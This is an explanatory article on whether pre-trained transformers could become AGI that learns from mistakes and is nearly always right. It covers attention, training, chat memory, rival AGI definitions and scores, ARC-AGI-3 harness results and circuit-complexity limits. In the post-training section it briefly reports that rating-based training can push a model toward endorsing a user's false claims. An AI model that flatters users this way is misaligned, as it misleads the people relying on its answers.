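# Could a pre-trained transformer become an artificial general intelligence that learns from its mistakes and is almost never wrong?

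## What a pre-trained transformer is and what is being asked of it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by letting each position use information from other positions. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now use it or a close relative. "Pre-trained" means that the network has been through the first and largest stage of training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well how a piece of text continues.

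Could a pre-trained transformer become an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) that learns from its mistakes and is almost never wrong? The answer depends a good deal on how the network computes its outputs and when its weights change.

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), a technical reference, describes essentially the whole transformer design in about 50 lines of pseudocode, while a working implementation takes thousands. The pseudocode contains nothing about Texas or arithmetic, so whatever a model gets right about either comes from its weights and the text it receives.

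### One question, from text to answer

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and recorded the model's internal state at every word and layer.

The text must first be converted into numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table learned during training. In Gemma, each vector has 2,560 numbers. This step causes some errors. Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in a mathematical review, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, that "apple" may enter the network as a single unit, with no direct representation of its letters.

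The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma, and each layer has two parts. The attention part compares a token's vector with those of the tokens before it and mixes in information from the ones that match. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the share that position *t* takes from position *s* is

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}$$

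where the "query" *q* and the "key" *k* are transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, and the weights determine the transformation. The shares add up to one, and a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector, so information accumulates from layer to layer.

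This is how information about Dallas reaches the end of the sentence. Zahedi and colleagues used a method that decodes an intermediate vector into the words it tends to produce in later layers. At the position of "Dallas", the word "Texas" ranked highly from layer 6 onwards. At the last position, the decoded word was "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" after that, and the model finally gave "Austin" a probability of 92%.

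A word that researchers can decode might still play no part in the calculation, so the team replaced the "Texas" component of the Dallas vector with a "California" component at layer 21 and reran the layers above. The answer became "Sacramento", at 89%. Over a larger set of such two-step questions, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The state's name was also readable at the final position, but the model did not use it there. In simpler country-and-capital prompts, replacing Russia's vector with Japan's changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21 but not from layer 22 onward, because later positions had already taken the information they needed from Russia's vector.

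These experiments used only short trivia questions that one small model, Gemma, answered correctly. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to find the same route from city to state to capital in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it cites earlier analyses that found the route in a Claude model. So the network does carry out intermediate steps, at least here, and does more than retrieve a memorised sentence. However, with a fault planted halfway, the model gave a false answer a probability of 89%, almost the same as for the true one, and nothing in the calculation checked "Sacramento" against a map.

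After its last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Krishnamurthy gives an example with only three possible words after "The dog chased". Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. A sampling program then draws one word at random using these probabilities, so "cat" appears about two times in three. Because of this random draw, the same weights can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing the scores before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at 2 it falls to 0.50 (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from the formula).

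The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. To save work, it keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a temporary cache. The user's words start the sequence and the model's output extends it, but both are processed in the same way, so a wrong word in the output becomes part of the input for every word after it.

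The context window limits how much text the model can process at once. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as typical, while *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news publication Transformer, reports that several models accept one to two million, or up to about 25 novels' worth. The model can no longer use text that falls outside the window, even if it is important.

### How training sets the weights

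The weights start as random numbers. During pre-training the model receives real documents, assigns a probability to each next token, and incurs a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

θ stands for all the weights and *x* for the tokens, and the sum runs over every position in every document. In the toy case above, the penalty for that position is −log 0.659, or about 0.42, if the document continues with "cat", and about 2.31 if it continues with "car". The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the total, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of text. Krishnamurthy puts the usual amount of training text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

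Pre-training is, in a narrow sense, learning from mistakes on an enormous scale, since every poor prediction contributes to a change in the weights. But a mistake here is a prediction that doesn't match the document, even if the document is wrong. A page that places Dallas in California shifts the weights towards that error, a good atlas shifts them away from it, and the net effect depends only on the balance of the training text.

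Post-training then turns a predictor of documents into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Part of it applies the same penalty to examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. When people do the judging, they rank alternative answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Developers then train the main model to raise the predicted score, with a deduction for drifting too far from where it began. Raters tend to prefer polite and agreeable replies, and Krishnamurthy notes that training on their rankings can therefore push a model towards endorsing a user's false claim.

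For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace human judgment. Nanochat, a small teaching system by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses a simple version of this method. It samples several solutions to a school maths problem, extracts the final number from each, awards 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, and adjusts the weights in favour of the solutions that score above average. This is closer to the everyday idea of learning from a mistake, because the model made the error itself and is corrected according to whether its answer is true. However, the method requires a problem with a known answer and a developer to run the training.

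### When the weights change, and why a chat can seem to remember

The weights change when somebody runs a training procedure. When the model writes an answer, the software multiplies the incoming vectors by the weights and leaves the weights unchanged. Companies build their products around fixed weights. Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company never to update the weights of a model under an existing identifier, so an improved version always gets a new identifier. The same page says that the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and slightly alter behaviour, so a model may behave differently from one month to the next with exactly the same weights.

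Telling a chatbot that it did well or badly does not change its weights, as the publication Transformer points out, though a company may collect such reactions and train a later version on them. According to Krishnamurthy, providers update deployed models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months.

There are limited exceptions. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train a small set of additional weights while the underlying Gemini model stays unchanged. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that directly edited some of its 27 billion weights and raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

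Yet users find that a chatbot remembers what they told it a minute ago, and sometimes what they told it months ago. Within a conversation, it can do this because it receives the earlier messages again each time. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers reach Claude keeps no record between requests by default, so the developer's program sends the entire conversation with each new message. The developer can even write some of the earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own. Anthropic is also testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers, so the developer no longer has to resend it, but this does not change the model's weights either.

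Memory carries over from one conversation to the next as stored text. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, saved short notes, usually when a user explicitly asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that reviews past conversations, writes a summary of the user, and supplies relevant parts of it as context in later chats. The process can revise a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there. Users can read and correct the summary, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that they can turn the memory settings off. A user could not easily do the same to a lesson held in the weights, because every user of the same model shares them.

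Suppose a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the user corrects it. For the rest of the conversation it answers "Canberra", because the correction is in its context window. If the user opens a new conversation with memory switched off, the model starts from the same weights and is as likely to answer "Sydney" as it was before the correction. With memory on, that user may get "Canberra" from then on, but the model is still as likely as before to tell everyone else "Sydney". Whether any of this counts as learning depends on the definition, and people in this debate use more than one.

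### Three demands that come apart

General ability, lasting learning from errors and an error rate close to zero are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. A pocket calculator is almost never wrong, but it handles a tiny range of problems and never improves. A human expert can turn to almost any subject and learns from errors for decades, but still makes them. Social media recommendation algorithms, which Transformer offers as an existing, partial example of machines that keep learning, adjust continuously to what users do but are neither general nor especially accurate. A language model in ordinary use covers more subjects than any expert, but its error rate varies greatly between subjects, and it keeps a correction only as long as it is in text the model can read.

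Progress on one demand can leave another unmet or make it harder to meet. A larger model may contain more knowledge and still lose every correction when the conversation ends. A model that declines all doubtful questions may rarely be wrong, but it would be less useful for all kinds of tasks. A system that keeps learning after release may acquire new errors along with the corrections.

Specialists disagree about how much general ability depends on lasting learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of such learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck to truly general systems. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said the company had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seems. The researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special mechanism. Transformer's article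 reports all three views. The disagreement is partly about how the technology will develop and partly about what would count as learning, and a definition can at least settle the second question.

### Two working definitions

*Learning from a mistake* is a lasting change, caused by an error, that makes the same and related errors rarer without damage elsewhere.

Each condition excludes something that could pass for learning. The change must be lasting, so a correction that disappears with the conversation does not count. It must be caused by an error, which excludes a new release that answers the question about Australia correctly only because its training text was better. It must extend to related errors, so it is not enough for a system to store one corrected sentence if it still answers "Sydney" when the user asks where the Australian parliament sits. It must also do no damage elsewhere,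 which excludes a repair that corrects the answer about Australia but makes the one about New Zealand wrong. Such damage is a real danger when training alters weights that many abilities share.

The definition doesn't specify where the change must take place. Transformer counts only weight updates as learning, and concludes that Claude "can't actually learn from its mistakes". Researchers often use the word this way, but here that choice of words would settle the question by itself. A person who keeps good notes and reliably consults them makes fewer errors. If a model with stored notes met all four conditions, it would be hard to justify denying that it learns. If it fails to meet them, the failure will show up in its answers, most likely in the related errors.

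*Near-flawless accuracy* is an error rate below a stated bound on a stated range of questions, reported together with the share left unanswered.

The range matters because a model's error rate depends on the questions it is asked. Krishnamurthy's formula for the rate of false claims averages over a particular distribution of questions, and the rate also depends on the sampling temperature. The same weights could meet the standard on school arithmetic and miss it on case law. The unanswered share matters because a model could avoid every mistake by answering nothing. If a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 2 of those wrong, its error rate on the answers it gave is only 0.5%, but it left 60% of the questions unanswered.

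Even a system that makes no errors must answer about 3,000 independent test questions to show, with 95% confidence, that its true error rate is below one in a thousand. That result applies only to the system as tested. At the 2026 meeting in Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that once models keep learning after release, safety tests done beforehand may no longer be valid. Accuracy tests have the same problem, because each lesson that changes the system's answers also weakens the evidence that those answers are reliable.

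## What would count as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and the same system can meet one definition in use and fail another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could work almost anywhere a human mind would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Learning after release was therefore part of the idea early on, but neither definition mentioned an error rate.

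Later definitions differ mainly in whether they are based on the work a system does, its abilities compared with a person's, or how quickly it learns something new.

### Doing the work people are paid for

Economic definitions count a system as AGI when it can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. A cruder version sets a profit threshold. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to a profit threshold, but not to a definition based on work, since an iPhone can't do most economically valuable work.

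A work-based definition doesn't mention learning, but many jobs require it. A new accountant spends months learning the firm's software, its clients and the mistakes they tend to make. A system that started each day with only what it knew on its first day would do that job badly unless somebody kept its instructions up to date. The system would also have to be as accurate as employers require people to be, so it would need near-flawless accuracy only in jobs where people already achieve it. The standard is strict for a pharmacist filling prescriptions and loose for a copywriter writing first drafts.

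The definition is also hard to apply in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares rival definitions and concludes that, under an economic definition, we cannot tell whether current systems qualify without evidence that they actually replace labour.

### Matching a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus, define AGI as an AI with at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a story or rotating a shape in the mind, into broad ones. They chose ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%, so a total score of 100% means AGI.

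| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a three-city trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
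| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
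| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition is a collection of task descriptions, not a fixed set of automatically graded questions. A person can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, so the 57% is best read as an informed estimate.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers linking pieces of information (4 points), remembering the gist of events and stories (3), and remembering things word for word (3). The first group includes keeping a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder, which is close to learning from a mistake as defined earlier. The team regards very long context windows and searches of outside documents as workarounds that hide the missing ability.

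Two smaller items also concern errors. In the adaptation test, worth 1 point, the system must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt was right. Avoiding hallucinations (plausible but false statements) is worth 4 points, and one sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, hallucinations and storage, which are together worth 15 of the 100 points.

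A system could therefore reach 85% without retaining any corrections. But AGI means 100%, so the definition requires lasting learning. It doesn't require near-flawless accuracy, because the standard is a proficient adult, and proficient adults misremember things.

GPT-5's total is now a year old. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the team has no comparable total for the much stronger models released since.

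### What an average conceals

Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 81, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is 0. Depending on the average, the system could be rated as about four-fifths of the way to AGI or as having made no progress.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is the wrong choice, because it lets a strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable storage, so a severe weakness in one place limits the rest. Fourati uses a general formula that contains both averages as special cases:

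$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* stands for the scores and *n* for their number. The result is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Below 0, it penalises weak scores even more heavily. Fourati's measure averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. The published total for GPT-5 is 57%, but the calculation uses 58%.

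The criticism is sound, but the replacement is too sensitive to scores near zero. In the example above, raising the tenth ability from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to about 57, while the arithmetic mean moves only from 81 to 81.1. A grader's decision to award one point for a feeble performance would matter more than almost any real improvement elsewhere. Fourati's calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the geometric mean isn't zero, and GPT-5's result of 16% depends on the number chosen. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason a point on one scale should equal a point on the other.

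Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) also criticizes the equal weights, arguing that speed and storage should not count the same because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds's sample weights don't solve this problem, though. They draw heavily on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and they give storage only 7%, less than in the original. With those weights, GPT-5's published profile would score about 64%, higher than with equal weights, even though the model has no storage.

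Reynolds is more persuasive about the limits of one-off testing. A model may score well today and poorly on similar problems tomorrow, once the helpful text is no longer in its context. Reynolds therefore wants separate measures of two things that a total score from a single session can't show: whether the model retains taught facts after a delay without outside support, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

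### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine

A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the arm has no pulse. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use this comparison to argue that scores on human tests don't automatically carry their human meaning when the test-taker is a language model. Psychologists choose and calibrate test questions on a particular population. In a common model of how this works, the answer to question *i* is

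$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where *ξ* is the hidden trait, *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on it, *α* is a constant and *ε* is noise. If people and language models differ in *λ*, the same score no longer indicates the same amount of the trait. Researchers call the required sameness measurement invariance, and they have to test for it.

A model can get an ordinary human score on a personality questionnaire by giving contradictory answers. Suppose it answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item, agreeing both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Scoring reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3 and the model appears about as outgoing as an ordinary person. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the trait averages lay between 2.89 and 3.66.

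This objection matters more for some uses of *A Definition of AGI* than for others. (Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers.) A model that can't summarise a story it read yesterday has failed at something useful, whatever the result reveals about human-style memory. The objection is stronger when someone treats the total score as a measure of general intelligence and expects it to predict performance on tasks outside the list. That inference works fairly well for people because those who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

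There is some evidence on whether language models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. In human test results, a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% across 19 language models and five benchmarks. Much of that may reflect release date, since later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer compared models within shorter periods, using four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for long reasoning. The 64% figure rests on only four models, and Krakauer treats the finding as provisional. If it holds, a high score in mathematics now predicts a model's other abilities less well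 than it used to.

Google DeepMind's framework addresses part of the problem by giving people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including learning and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), and propose comparing each system's scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. But on a task where the best people are wrong a third of the time, a system could outrank nearly everyone and still make many mistakes. The paper describes only hypothetical systems' profiles, and it lists learning and metacognition among the areas with few good tests.

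### Acquiring new skills quickly

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, so a high score may reveal little about how it would handle an unfamiliar task. He argued that tests should instead measure how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, a foundation that develops tests on this principle, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

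This definition centers on learning and does not require near-flawless accuracy. Anyone who explores an unfamiliar problem has to try things that fail, and the important measure is how few failures it takes to solve the problem.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and confirmed that people can solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

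The first scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%, and a dispute followed over whether the test understated its ability. A program called a harness passes the state of the game to the model and controls what the model can carry from one move to the next. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an alternative that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the context grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

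ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own methods for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

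Many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made the same mistake and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That is still a large improvement between successive models.

The two best scores come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, but at the same setting, "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Across all six settings, the Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the Provider Adapter scores never fell below 96.7%. The model was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from what the software preserved between moves. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules of a game but often lost track of them. Strands Agents, which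 develops harness software, claims a similar jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but the higher figure is the vendor's own.

Which score counts as the model's depends partly on what the score is for. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone writes better software around it. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The higher score is important evidence of what a pre-trained transformer could become, since it shows what the network can do with access to its earlier reasoning.

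Astra also learned efficiently by the foundation's measure. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what had happened. GPT-5's score of zero for adaptation is therefore a poor guide to the newest models.

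But ARC-AGI-3 measures learning only over short periods. Human participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, whereas "any skill a human can" acquire includes surgery and contract law, which take years to learn. In the Standard harness, a model's notes last for only one environment, and its score doesn't depend on whether it could use them a month later. The test can therefore show that a system learns from its errors within a task, but not whether that learning lasts.

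When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and in September it said of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It reasoned that the games, unlike most of the world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence to call Astra AGI was lacking.

### One system, several verdicts and dates

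On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary on the exchange by the consultancy Forrester, agrees with Marcus about Huang but criticises Marcus for helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then turning to a list of ten requirements from a bet. Several of those requirements look more like superintelligence (ability far beyond that of any person).

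Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several definitions of AGI. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did not, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The skill-acquisition result in particular needs rechecking, because it rests partly on a best score of 24% in a 2025 ARC competition.

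Forecasts also depend on the definition. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date by which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The experts gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two conditions sound almost alike, since a job is largely a collection of tasks. Respondents seem to picture different things when they think about tasks and whole occupations, and a date for "AGI" given without its condition could refer to either.

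Forecasts tied to a specific test can fail much sooner. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year and named hallucinations and continual learning among the obstacles. Without scores for later models, nobody can say how close the best system has come. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that people would continue to need fewer actions than machines, but Astra passed the human baseline about six months after the launch.

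## Whether the transformer design limits what a model can work out

A new model can overturn a forecast within months, but a mathematical proof about the transformer design applies to every model that shares it, however large. Existing proofs concern how much sequential work a network can do before it produces a token, and their conclusions change greatly when the model can write down intermediate results.

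### One pass through the layers

The model makes one pass through its layers to produce each token. Gemma, the small model from the Dallas example, has 34 layers, and each uses only what the layers below it have produced. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must therefore fit into 34 layers. A longer input doesn't allow more of these steps, because it gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers.

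Suppose five balls numbered 1 to 5 start in order, and a text says to swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 4 and 2. The final order is 3, 4, 5, 2, 1. Reversing the order of the first two swaps gives 5, 4, 1, 2, 3, so counting the swaps is not enough to find the final order. A light switch is easier to track because, even after thousands of flips, its state depends only on whether the number of flips was odd or even, and a network can count all the flips at once.

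Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use a similar puzzle in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* as their standard example of tracking a changing state. They show that the same structure appears in tracking who holds which coin in a story, which value a variable has in a program, or where the chess pieces stand after a list of moves.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided its numbers have "logarithmic precision". A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a certain kind and size can solve it at every input length. The circuits are made of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that output 1 if at least *k* of their inputs are 1. As the input gets longer, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of its length, and the number of layers of gates can't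 grow at all. The class still includes multiplication, division and sorting.

The proof replaces the parts of the transformer with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that attention is the hard part to replace, since it averages many numbers. Counting gates can compute the average in a constant number of layers, so a fixed stack of transformer layers becomes a fixed stack of gate layers.

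Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each stored value grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens that is some multiple of 20 bits, enough to identify any position in the text. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for these models: on long enough inputs, they can't tell whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to far higher precision than is practical, so the exact number of bits matters little to the general conclusion.

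Most complexity theorists believe that the five-ball puzzle lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The puzzle is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits may grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class, the limit on tracking balls would disappear. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers can't yet rule out the more surprising possibility that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. A constant-depth method does exist for the four-ball version of the puzzle.

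If the conjecture holds, the theorem rules out a fixed network that is exactly right at every length, but not one that is right up to a certain length. Neighbouring swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs again, so 1,000 swaps reduce to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. At that rate, 34 layers could in principle be enough for a very long list. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that a transformer might solve such problems easily when the input is short.

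He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a puzzle closely related to the ball puzzle, with 60 possible states. They gave the networks the correct running result at every position as a training target, so too little guidance in training could not explain a failure. In a single pass, a two-layer network tracked the result for about 8 steps, a four-layer network for about 30, and an eight-layer network for about 110.

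### What written steps add

The task is easier if the model writes down the new order after every swap. Each step then requires only the last written order and the next swap in the list, so step 10,000 takes the same amount of work as step 1. Each written token re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so the next pass starts from a result that the previous pass computed. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

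Li and colleagues trained transformers to find the result of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. When the networks wrote out the intermediate orders, even shallow ones learned the task. In a third version, the networks had to predict the intermediate orders during training but could not read them back, and they did not learn to solve the task well. So the improvement came from feeding the intermediate orders back in, not from the extra training alone.

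He and colleagues ran the test in reverse. Their networks scored 100% on sequences of up to 128 elements when they wrote out their steps. When the team replaced the written steps with meaningless filler before asking for the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing blindly among 60 states.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*. The last row of the table comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

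| Written steps | What suitable weights can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to *n* | Any process with a fixed number of states, including the five-ball puzzle |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

"Polynomial time" means that an ordinary program needs at most some fixed power of *n* steps, which covers most of the calculations people run on computers. For this result, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves along a tape while reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction of movement. To read the tape, it adds up the movements so far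 to get the machine's current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position, and retrieves the symbol written then.

These results depend on assumptions, and those behind the limit differ from those behind the gain.

- **The limit on a single pass** assumes a fixed number of layers, inputs that can grow without end, logarithmic precision, and a demand for exact answers on every input. The model must not read its own output. For the ball puzzle, TC⁰ and NC¹ must also be different classes.
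- **The gain from polynomially many steps** assumes an idealised form of attention that divides itself equally among the best-matching positions. A position may draw on earlier positions but not on itself, and the network may rescale selected parts of a vector separately. Precision has to grow with the combined length of the input and the steps.

The gain also requires enough space to write out the intermediate steps. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*³ steps would mean writing a billion tokens, at least 500 times the largest context windows mentioned earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation. Still, nothing in the theory suggests that computers can solve any kind of problem that a transformer with enough space to write can't.

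### What the weights could do and what training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will reach them. One puzzle studied by He and colleagues can be solved by a known method of constant depth, so a network could in principle be right every time without writing out any steps. But the trained networks scored 25% on sequences of 128 elements. They had learned the part of the answer that can be found by counting and guessed the rest.

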